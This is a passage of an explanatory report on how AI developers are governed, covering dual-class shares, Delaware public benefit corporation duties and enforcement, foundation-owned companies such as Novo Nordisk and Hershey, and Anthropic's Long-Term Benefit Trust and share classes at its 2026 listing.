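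Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are also a selected sample. They can afford to develop frontier AI because their earlier bets succeeded, while founders who used the same freedom badly are now mostly overlooked. Mark Pincus had 70 votes per share when his games company, Zynga, listed at $10 a share in 2011, and in 2022 a larger rival agreed to buy it for $9.86 a share.

A broader sample is less discouraging than Zynga. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Ritter's data on technology companies that listed from 1980 onwards. In the three years after listing, those with dual-class shares returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, while those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. But three years is too short to show what happens when founders stay in control for two decades, as Page and Brin have.

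## What public benefit corporation status requires and who can enforce it

Founders with a majority of the votes can choose a company's directors, but the directors still owe legal duties to all shareholders. The company's legal form partly determines how freely the directors can spend its money on protecting the public.

### What directors owe at an ordinary company

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued Meta's directors, including Zuckerberg, for running the company in a way that damaged his other investments. Delaware's Court of Chancery set out his argument in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024). Institutions with investments across the market owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, so most of its investors did better when the economy did better. McRitchie alleged that Meta pursued users' attention at the expense of their safety. He pointed out that Meta spent $44 billion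 buying back shares in 2021, while the board boasted of spending $5 billion on safety.

Suppose a new feature would earn Meta $1 billion but cost other listed companies $3 billion. An investor who owned 1% of every company would gain $10 million through Meta and lose $30 million through the rest. Under McRitchie's theory, Meta's directors had a duty to such investors to reject the feature.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the case. He held that directors serve shareholders as owners of that company, regardless of their other investments. He agreed that companies can profit by pushing costs onto others, but thought regulation was a better remedy than company law. If Delaware used its company law to prevent such harm, companies could incorporate in another state. Laster also cited a warning from law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that investors' wider interests can conflict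 with the public's. Someone who owns every company in an industry may want them all to produce less and charge more. By the same logic, an investor in several AI developers might welcome a slower race between them, but also higher prices.

Even if McRitchie had won, the ruling would not have covered harm that doesn't reduce the value of anyone's shares. Much of the harm that AI safety work aims to prevent could be of this kind.

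The ruling leaves directors considerable freedom to protect the public. Laster wrote that they can and should consider effects on society when judging what will increase the company's long-term value, because a company that becomes a pariah will struggle to create lasting value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) likewise argues that boards may reduce harm to outsiders but have no obligation to do so. Directors also may not knowingly break the law for profit, even if the gain would exceed the fine. A binding safety law would therefore constrain the directors of every Delaware company, whatever its stated purpose.

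Courts can rule against directors who admit that they are not trying to benefit shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence that Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled the classified-advertising site Craigslist, had adopted to preserve its community-minded culture. eBay, a minority shareholder, had brought the case. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) cites it for the rule that directors must promote the company's value for its shareholders' benefit. Newmark and Buckmaster held most of the votes, but that control did not by itself protect a decision they defended on grounds other than shareholder benefit.

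Some scholars dispute how far that rule extends. Dammann notes that even those who accept it agree that boards have wide latitude, and that a board is generally safe if it says that protecting others serves shareholders in the long term.

### How the statute changes the duty

Delaware has allowed companies to become public benefit corporations (PBCs) since August 2013. The charter must identify the company as a PBC and name at least one specific benefit to people or interests other than its shareholders. Delaware's *Public Benefit Corporations* statute requires directors to balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people the company materially affects, but it does not assign weights to the three.

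The safety programme described earlier costs $100 million, saves the company $60 million and prevents $200 million of harm to other people. Directors of an ordinary company would have trouble defending it if they admitted that shareholders would lose $40 million, but directors of a PBC could approve it and say openly that they did so to prevent harm to others.

The directors could probably also refuse to spend the $40 million. They satisfy their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that at least some sensible person would approve. A sensible person might well refuse to spend $40 million of shareholders' money on strangers, so a court would be unlikely to intervene. A board that refused to spend $1 million to prevent the same $200 million of harm would find its decision harder to defend. Dammann considers this protection very similar to the business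 judgment rule, except that a leniently worded test of reasonableness replaces the requirement of good faith.

Owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not usually give a director a conflict of interest. A director with $1 billion of the company's shares could vote against a costly safety measure and still count as disinterested, unless the same holding would create a conflict at an ordinary company.

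Directors who fail to balance properly are also unlikely to pay damages personally. Many charters contain an exculpation clause, which protects directors from damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Under the PBC statute, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise.

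At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then assesses the company's success. An AI developer could therefore choose an easy standard, such as the number of safety papers it publishes. The statute does not require more frequent statements, publication or an outside assessment, though a company's charter or bylaws can. Nevada law imposed all three requirements on xAI until the company dropped its benefit status.

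Anthropic tells investors that it is "required to balance" the interests of shareholders and the public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says public benefit corporation status *allows* the board to pursue both. Both descriptions are accurate, because directors must consider the public but have wide freedom to decide how much profit to give up for it.

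### Who can sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At an unlisted company, they must own at least 2%.

Anthropic (2026) set the price of its public offering at $83 a share, so $2 million is about 24,100 shares, or roughly one in every 41,000 on sale. A small fund or a few wealthy employees could meet that threshold. At an unlisted company worth $500 billion, shareholders would need $10 billion of stock. Going public therefore made it much easier to bring a case over Anthropic's mission, though it also exposed the company to more investors. SpaceX's general threshold for suits on the company's behalf is 3% of the shares, which is thousands of times higher in dollar terms.

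Plaintiffs who own enough stock must still meet the usual conditions for a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. For example, they must have owned shares when the conduct they object to took place. The earlier version of the statute, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), applied the ownership threshold only to derivative suits. Since 2020, the threshold has applied to every action to enforce the balancing duty, including those that shareholders bring on their own behalf.

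Neither the people the company harms nor the people it is supposed to benefit can sue under the statute. Dammann explains that if a charter promised to support a particular city's economy, the city could not sue over a broken promise. Anthropic's stated beneficiary is humanity, so almost none of its beneficiaries can enforce the duty. Someone injured by a product can still bring an ordinary liability claim, and governments can enforce other laws and agreements, but those powers do not come from PBC status.

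Shareholders with the right to sue may have little reason to do so. A company that neglects the public often makes more money, so its shareholders have usually suffered no loss for which a court could award damages. They could ask for an order changing the company's conduct, but they would have to pay for a difficult case that mostly benefited other people. Lawyers who work for a share of the money recovered would have little reason to take it. A shareholder who objects to too much safety spending has a stronger financial motive to sue but faces the same lenient test. In practice, the balancing duty probably protects directors from shareholders more than it protects the public.

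### How a company leaves the form

A company becomes a PBC, or stops being one, by amending its charter. The board must approve the amendment and then put it to a shareholder vote. Delaware has made that vote progressively easier to win.

| Period | Vote needed to become a PBC | Vote needed to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 90% | Two-thirds |
| 2015–2020 | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Since July 2020 | Majority | Majority |

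The law firm Faegre Drinker says the 2020 change was meant to make it easier for companies to become PBCs. The same amendments largely ended shareholders' right to demand cash for their stock when a company converted, a right that, according to JD Supra, seems to have deterred some conversions. But the easier vote also applies when a company gives up PBC status, so the reform made that status less secure while encouraging companies to adopt it.

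The vote requires a majority of all outstanding shares entitled to vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. A company can also give up PBC status by merging into an ordinary company, and since 2020 the PBC statute has required no special vote for such a merger.

A charter can require more than a simple majority to drop PBC status or change the stated benefit. Dammann collected the charters of all 19 PBCs that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet bought a business, and found that only four did this. Thirteen of the other 15 required a supermajority to change other parts of their charters, so their lawyers clearly knew how to write such rules.

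Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general vote. Under Delaware's default rule, that would be enough to block an exit from public benefit corporation status, or to approve one that the board had proposed. Anthropic has added its own obstacles, and Stokel-Walker reports that changing its structure would take substantial agreement from several parties.

A company can also change its stated purpose and remain a PBC. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to developing AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The change does not seem to have weakened Anthropic's purpose, and the new wording arguably fits catastrophic risks better. But under both versions, the board decides what is responsible.

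Delaware law permits stricter commitments than the PBC form. In his decision on Meta, Laster explained that a charter can limit a company's purpose so narrowly that directors have no power to act outside it, and a court could declare void any act that exceeds it. An AI developer could in principle use such a clause to rule out a line of business. The clause would be clearer for a court to enforce than a PBC's duty to balance interests, but it would give directors less room to adapt if the dangers changed.

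### What listed benefit corporations have done

Nine of the 19 companies in Dammann's study had dual-class shares, and two of those nine also had a supermajority rule protecting their PBC status. Dual-class shares were more common among the PBCs than among ordinary companies of similar size and age, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Extra votes let founders protect the mission while they believe in it, but also make it easier for them to abandon it if they change their minds.

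In most other respects, the PBCs resembled the ordinary companies. None had made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit. Their environmental and social scores did not differ significantly, although with so few PBCs the comparison could easily miss a real difference. Those scores also reflect how a company treats its workers and the environment more than whether it would give up a profitable but dangerous product.

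Dammann thinks it is too early to tighten the law. The first PBC to go public, the education company Laureate, did so only in 2017, and most of the law firms that took PBCs public had done it just once. Firms with more experience wrote charters with stronger commitments, which suggests that charters may improve as more firms gain experience. But founders who care more about the mission may seek out experienced lawyers, so the lawyers' experience may not be the cause of the stronger commitments.

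Investors have shown little resistance to the form. *The Future or Fancy*, an early empirical study by Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2020), found that leading venture capital funds put substantial money into private PBCs, a result Dammann also cites. These funds need high returns, so they presumably do not expect PBC status to reduce their returns much. This helps an AI developer that needs capital, but it also suggests that investors doubt the status will lead directors to make large financial sacrifices.

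In February 2021, Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC. Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of voting shareholders had supported the change, including the vast majority of its largest shareholders. The count included insiders' shares, which carried ten votes each. ImpactAlpha reports that Veeva's founder, Peter Gassner, told shareholders the conversion would align the charter with how the company already operated. Shareholders were therefore approving a successful company's existing conduct, so the vote is little evidence of how they would react to a costly new commitment.

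Share prices are not much more informative. Veeva's stock rose 14-fold between its 2013 listing and 2021, but nearly all of that gain came before it converted to a PBC. Few listed companies have converted, so unrelated news at one of them could dominate the average market reaction. Among companies that listed as PBCs, the shoe company Allbirds lost more than 90% of its value within three years, and the indoor-farming company AppHarvest went bankrupt in 2023. But many young companies in the same industries failed without being PBCs.

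These companies are also a poor guide to frontier AI. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that all of them are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. An insurer or an eyewear company can often serve its public purpose and its customers with the same product. It rarely has to decide whether to withhold its most profitable product because it might harm people who never bought it.

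### Legal cover, or a label that directors can reinterpret

PBC status could matter most when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. In Gadinis's view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price. Ordinary boards can sometimes refuse a high bid if they believe the company will be worth more later, so PBC status helps most when directors have no financial argument for refusing.

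When founders or a trust control the board, a hostile takeover is close to impossible, but that control does not protect directors from every shareholder lawsuit, as the Craigslist case showed. If Anthropic's directors delayed a model and admitted that the delay would permanently cost shareholders money, PBC status would give them a defence that founder control alone does not. PBC status would matter less if they could plausibly present the delay as good for the company's reputation, because the business judgment rule would probably protect them anyway.

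The opposing view is that PBC status is only a label that anyone who controls the board and the votes can remove. A listed company could not remove it as quietly as xAI did, because it would have to explain the proposal to shareholders and hold a vote. That publicity might deter a company that relies on its reputation for safety to attract customers and staff.

Directors can avoid that embarrassment by keeping public benefit status and reinterpreting the mission. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance post, Anthropic's founders believe that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. They may be right, but directors could use that view to defend a faster launch as a way of serving humanity, and a court applying the statute's lenient test would have little basis to disagree.

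## The record of companies owned by foundations

A company's stated purpose is only as secure as the commitment of the people who choose its directors. In northern Europe, a foundation's board often chooses them. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) define enterprise foundations, also called industrial foundations, as independent, self-governing bodies that own companies but have no owners themselves. They control the brewer Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Enterprise foundations are the closest precedent with good data for a trust or charity that controls an AI developer.

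### How an industrial foundation works

Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. Typically, a founder near the end of a career gives a controlling stake to a new foundation instead of selling it or leaving it to heirs. Hansmann and Thomsen explain in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018) that Danish law makes this gift irrevocable. The founder picks the foundation's first directors, and after that the board usually elects its own members. Carlsberg's foundation is an exception, because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its whole board.

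A foundation with most of the votes can block any hostile bid or shareholder revolt, and its directors have little money at stake. They earn a fixed fee, which averages about $13,000 a year, and rarely if ever own shares in the company. Their average age is 64, so few are trying to impress a future employer. A government regulator enforces the charter and the law, but it cannot overrule business decisions, and it can remove directors only for gross violations, not for poor management. Economic models of entrenchment predict that these companies will be badly run.

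The foundation's main purpose is usually to look after the company. Hansmann and Thomsen cite the Hempel Foundation's charter as typical. It puts the continuation and development of the Hempel companies first, and then directs profits to cultural, scientific and other charitable causes. A Danish foundation therefore seldom has to choose between its mission and its company's success, whereas the trustees of an AI developer may have to.

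### Profit, debt and survival

Hansmann and Thomsen report that foundation-owned companies in Denmark had about the same average return on equity as other Danish companies between 1982 and 2008, with steadier earnings. But they warn that the comparison favors foundation-owned companies, because foreign buyers often acquire Denmark's most profitable investor-owned companies, which then drop out of the sample, while foundations generally refuse to sell. A shortage of capital may also raise foundation-owned companies' average return by limiting them to their best projects. Smaller foundation-owned companies tend to do worse than their peers, while larger ones tend to do better.

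Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, tested more directly for patience. They compared 394 foundation-owned companies with tens of thousands of other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012, adjusting for size, profitability and industry. They also used an index of long-term behaviour, scored from 0 to 1, that combines measures of investment, employment and financing. The table gives the estimated difference that foundation ownership makes. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 10% level.

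| Outcome | Against all other companies | Against large companies | Against family companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | +10.7 points | +8.0 points | +6.4 points |
| Managers leaving per year, after a profitable year | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Long-term index, overall | +0.012 | +0.007 | +0.010 |
| Financing part of the index | +0.040 | +0.045 | +0.040 |
| Employment part of the index | +0.003† | +0.004† | +0.004† |
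| Investment part of the index | +0.016 | −0.028 | +0.002† |

The clearest difference is that foundation-owned companies rely less on debt. They finance about half of their assets with equity, compared with 42% at other companies, so they can absorb larger losses before they fail. The evidence on investment is much weaker. Large foundation-owned companies scored lower on the investment index than other large companies. The index also records only whether a company reports any research and development costs, not how much it spends, so it is a poor test of whether foundations support more research.

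Top managers at foundation-owned companies leave less often in normal times, but this job security largely disappears after a loss. Thomsen and colleagues estimate a separate effect for loss-making years. With that effect added, foundation-owned companies lose slightly more managers in those years than companies in general, and about 0.07 more a year than family companies. Foundations may find it easier to dismiss a manager than families do to dismiss a relative.

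Foundation-owned companies also last longer. Thomsen and colleagues estimate that 30% survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. However, they count most sales and mergers, as well as bankruptcies, as failures to survive. Many foundations have charters that require them to keep the company, so part of the difference reflects their refusal to sell.

### Cause and selection

Founders do not usually create a foundation until a company is well established, often about 30 years after starting it. Companies that fail early therefore never become foundation-owned, which exaggerates the survival gap. To address this, Thomsen and colleagues looked only at companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies no longer existed, compared with 80% of the others. This removes the bias from early failures, but founders presumably still choose foundations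 for companies they expect to last.

Thomsen and colleagues accept that selection is very likely, meaning that patient companies may choose foundation ownership rather than become patient because of it. They advise against forcing companies to adopt it. Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, helped fund the wider research project, with a guarantee of scientific freedom.

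Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of the selection problem by comparing foundations with each other. They studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and scored each foundation on features that might help its directors judge the company objectively. A foundation scored a point if:

- no more than two of its directors also sat on the company's board
- the company had other shareholders, whether private or on the stock exchange (one point for either)
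- the foundation owned more than one company
- the foundation had a separate office
- its charter included a general charitable purpose.

The average return on assets was 5%, and each additional point of separation was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, while those that shared more earned 3.8%. Returns were highest with a small overlap, in which one or two people, up to a quarter of the foundation's board, sat on both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this overlap keeps a foundation informed without leaving its directors to supervise themselves.

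Profitable companies might be better able to afford separate boards and offices, so Hansmann and Thomsen also examined data from 1998. Foundations' scores that year predicted their companies' profits in 2003–2008, but profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. This supports the view that governance affects profit, although one year's profit is an erratic measure. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the relationship was not statistically significant, but few foundations changed their governance enough in five years for this to be a strong test.

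Companies also replaced their chief executives more often when the scores were higher. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a change in a given year by about 1.6, and the relationship seemed stronger when profits were low. A foundation that nobody can remove may therefore still hold managers to account if its board is detached enough from them.

Denmark's foundation-owned banks did much worse. From 1988 the law allowed cooperative savings banks to become listed companies controlled by foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only 6 survived to 2009, and some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks. Until 2011, the law required most of each foundation's directors to also sit on the bank's board. Another difference, Hansmann and Thomsen point out, is that no admired founder had created these banks and entrusted them to the directors. They think directors of successful foundations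 may work hard because they see themselves as the founder's heirs.

### Novo Nordisk

In October 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out much of the board of Novo Nordisk, which it controls with more than 25% of the shares and more than 70% of the votes (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). The company was losing ground to competitors in the United States. It had cut its profit growth forecast three times that year and announced 9,000 layoffs, as The Sun reported.

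According to Novo Nordisk (2025), its board proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted broader change and the two could not agree. On 14 November, seven of the twelve directors stepped down, including the chair, Helge Lund. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016.

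The foundation acted mainly for speed. Sørensen said the company's environment was moving too fast to wait for the annual meeting in March, four months later. He supported the new chief executive's transformation plans and wanted to regain growth. His longer-term aim was to spend two to three years as chair and find a successor who could lead the company into the 2030s. No outside investor could have forced the foundation to do any of this, yet it responded to a commercial slump much as an impatient investor might have. Because it stepped in to restore growth, its behaviour is weak evidence of whether a foundation would slow down a company whose growth endangered other people.

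The intervention also weakened the separation between the two boards. One shared director is within the range that Hansmann and Thomsen associate with the highest returns, but their measure counts shared directors regardless of their positions. As chair of both boards, Sørensen leads the foundation's board, which is supposed to judge his work at the company. He told investors that the foundation did not want this kind of governance in the future, according to BioSpace.

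The chair of another large Danish foundation, Majken Schultz of the Carlsberg Foundation, said the dispute had confirmed that her foundation should take the opposite approach (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). She thinks it is important for the company to understand any red lines the foundation has. An AI developer's trustees could set such limits before a launch, which may work better than replacing the board afterwards.

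### Hershey

In 2002, the American chocolate maker Hershey was under the control of a charity, the Milton Hershey School Trust, which funds a boarding school for children from poor families. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reports that the trust owned about 32% of the company's shares and had 77% of the votes. Those shares made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets. In July 2002, news broke that the trustees planned to sell the controlling stake and spread the money across other investments, and Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30.

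Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervises the state's charitable trusts, sued to stop the sale. He was running for governor at the time and argued that a sale would lead to layoffs and plant closures. The trust's deed allowed the trustees to sell, and its purpose was to help the children, not the town. But he argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*. After he won a preliminary injunction, the trustees abandoned the sale and the shares fell to $65.

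Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale of Hershey cost shareholders $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. The trust's loss alone was about $62,000 per Hershey employee. The trust's continued control did not protect those employees permanently. In 2007 Hershey announced layoffs, plant closures and a new factory in Mexico.

Klick and Sitkoff take the jump in the share price as evidence that the trustees had been supervising the company poorly. They argue that good supervisors would already have made the changes buyers expected to profit from. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this is one event at one company, and that Hershey's shares beat its industry and the wider market over the surrounding four years. A buyer might also have paid extra to combine Hershey with another business, which even excellent trustees could not have done alone. The price jump shows that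 control was worth more to a buyer, but it does not show that the trust had run Hershey badly.

The trust's dependence on Hershey may have made the company too cautious, though outsiders could mistake that caution for patience. According to Klick and Sitkoff, Milton Hershey's successor worried that swings in cocoa prices would threaten the school's income. When demand soared after the Second World War, he rationed chocolate and stored cocoa beans instead of building more capacity. Partly for this reason, Hershey still lacks the international presence of its main rivals.

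### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Separate boards are the easiest of these conditions for an AI developer to copy. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the board whose majority it elects, while the OpenAI Foundation began with nearly the same directors as the company it controls. If the Danish pattern applies, trustees also need one or two well-informed people close to the company, especially when judging technical risks.

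A public supervisor can hold trustees to their legal duties, but the record gives little reason to expect supervision to improve their decisions. Danish foundations must disclose transactions that involve conflicts of interest, and Hansmann and Thomsen know of very few cases of self-dealing. But the Danish regulator did not prevent the bank failures. Pennsylvania's attorney general had more influence over Hershey, but he used it to protect a local economy at the expense of the charity's main beneficiaries. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so state attorneys general supervise it and could face similar political pressures. The terms of Anthropic's trust determine who can hold its trustees to their purpose.

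Industrial foundations rely on their companies for much of their wealth, so they have a reason to want those companies run well. Returns in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample were highest where the foundation owned between half and three-quarters of the equity. The OpenAI Foundation has a large stake in OpenAI, but Anthropic's trust has no stake in Anthropic and so lacks this incentive.

AI developers differ most from the Danish model in how much money they need and how fast their industry changes. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their growth from their own cash flow, which frontier AI developers cannot yet do. Brewing and container shipping also change slowly enough for part-time directors to keep up. When Novo Nordisk's market changed quickly, its foundation decided it needed its own chair in charge of the company.

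Another part of the theory is more encouraging for AI. Hansmann and Thomsen explain that nonprofit control is most useful where customers cannot judge what they are buying, because managers who cannot keep the profits have less reason to exploit them. Customers can usually judge beer, but few can tell how safe an AI model is. In *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen also argues that foundation ownership can improve a company's sustainability and its long-term effect on society, but only with exceptional leadership and robust governance. However, as with listed public benefit corporations, a good record of that kind is a poor guide to whether a company would hold back a dangerous product.

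The review *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* concludes that the model is financially sustainable but needs a climate of good governance, which is not guaranteed. If Danish directors' main purpose is to keep a company prosperous, its accounts show roughly how well they are doing. Trustees responsible for the safe development of AI have no comparable figure, and the company's revenue could grow every year while they were failing.

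## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and founder share

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, as the directors of most Danish foundations do, but they have no claim on the company's profits. A single share lets them elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders control another share, which carries a majority of the general shareholder vote. Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and launched the present one in 2023. It created the founders' share for its stock market listing on 19 November 2026.

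### The 2023 design

Anthropic set up the trust because it expected AI to have very large effects on the general public, who cannot bargain with the company over terms as customers, workers and suppliers can. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to anyone who represents it. Anthropic wanted a majority of its directors to be accountable both to shareholders and to a body with no financial stake in the company.

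The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, set up to pursue a goal rather than to hold property for named people. Its goal is the same as Anthropic's, and the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances shareholders' interests with the public's. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance post, the trust's terms can be enforced by the company and by shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. As with the PBC statute, enforcement therefore depends on people who may have little financial reason to demand more caution.

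Anthropic gave the trust its powers through a new class of stock, Class T. At first the trustees could elect one of the company's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic met fundraising targets, and the trust would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic phased in these powers because it wanted time to correct mistakes and thought young companies worked best with few people to consult. The same reform also created a board seat for its newer investors.

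Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme risks and not to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. It expected them, for example, to make sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers and not to put being first to market above everything else.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and left several ways to change it. It expected the trustees to make most changes by agreement with either the board or the other shareholders. But a "failsafe" let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

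### Doubts about whether the trust had any power

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the failsafe might leave the trustees unable to do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the trust's terms. If the trustees elected directors who wanted to hold back a profitable model, investors might be able to rewrite the trust, and trustees who expected this might never elect such directors. Others replied that the trustees would still have some power, even if it was limited. Trustees who lost such a fight could also resign in public, which would embarrass a company that promotes itself as safe.

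The company's charter turned out to favour the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later post, found that Class T stock lasts until the trust agrees to convert it, and that Anthropic cannot take away the holder's powers while the stock exists. Anthropic also had to give the trust five days to intervene before any transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes. The post describes a 2% threshold as preferable.

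The two readings could both have been right if the charter required the trust's consent but the trust agreement let shareholders change or dissolve the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the charter as Anthropic amended it in September 2026, before the listing. It still contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust, so loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The trust also seemed to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which could limit its choice of directors.

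Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who studied Ben & Jerry's, saw the failsafe as the best feature of the design. He told Gioino in June 2026 that trustees would back off from plans investors strongly opposed, because they would not want to lose their positions. That pressure protects investors from trustees with poor judgment. But it would also restrain the trustees most when a safety measure was expensive, which is when the trust's independence is especially important.

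### Slow appointments, then a majority

Anthropic had planned for the trust's predecessor to elect its first director in 2023. The trust elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, a year later. Critics thought this was slow for a body meant to oversee a fast-moving company. Defenders answered that the charter set the earliest date for each appointment, not a deadline, and that taking some months to find the right person was reasonable.

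The board later grew to seven seats. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, joined in February 2026, and the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April. Anthropic then announced that trust-appointed directors held a majority of the board. This was well before September 2027, the deadline for that majority used by Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust's record.

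Outsiders struggled to work out which directors made up that majority. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention that the trust had chosen him. Kingston came to think that Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, toward the majority. By October, loops had concluded by elimination that Liddell held the fourth seat.

The trust's majority lasted little more than a month. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust still had the right to elect a majority, but the seat remained vacant in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

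The trustees changed even more than the directors. Anthropic's board had chosen the first five after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, a policy research organisation
- Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action
- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation
- Zach Robinson, who ran Effective Ventures, a charity.

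Only Shah, the chair, remains. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at a US government institute, according to the LessWrong version of Stein-Perlman's essay. The other trustees at the listing were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth position was vacant. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs joined only in October 2026.

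### The five classes of stock

Anthropic listed at $83 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that its public offering and a private sale to seven technology companies raised about $107 billion, or nearly $120 billion once the underwriters bought extra shares. The public could buy only one of the company's five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
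|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and other investors | One per share, but 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
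| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general vote | None |

Class A holders have very little influence. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning in its *Form S-1* that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. Class E gives employees a vote on specific protections in the company's structure, including one on the trust's choice of directors, but no ownership stake.

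Class N shares let large suppliers invest in Anthropic without gaining votes in general shareholder decisions, though the suppliers have other rights under their contracts with the company. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google owned 13.4%. The seven buyers in the private sale, which included Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, also received Class N shares. These shares generally convert to Class A when a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund.

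Class T has no expiry date. It carries no general vote, so the trust's power to elect directors is separate from the founders' 50.1%.

Class F was the main change at the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the aim was to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic described the founders in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in the Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?*, carried by KSL.

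The Class F vote stays at 50.1% however many shares Anthropic issues. Ordinary ten-vote shares would not keep the founders' vote fixed. If the founders owned 9.3% of the company in ten-vote shares and everyone else's shares carried one vote, the founders would have 50.6% of the votes. Their vote would fall to 48% if Anthropic then issued new shares equal to a tenth of its existing stock, or to about 16% if they instead gave away four-fifths of their shares. With Class F, they would keep their majority even if both happened. Facebook's abandoned 2016 plan for non-voting shares had a similar aim.

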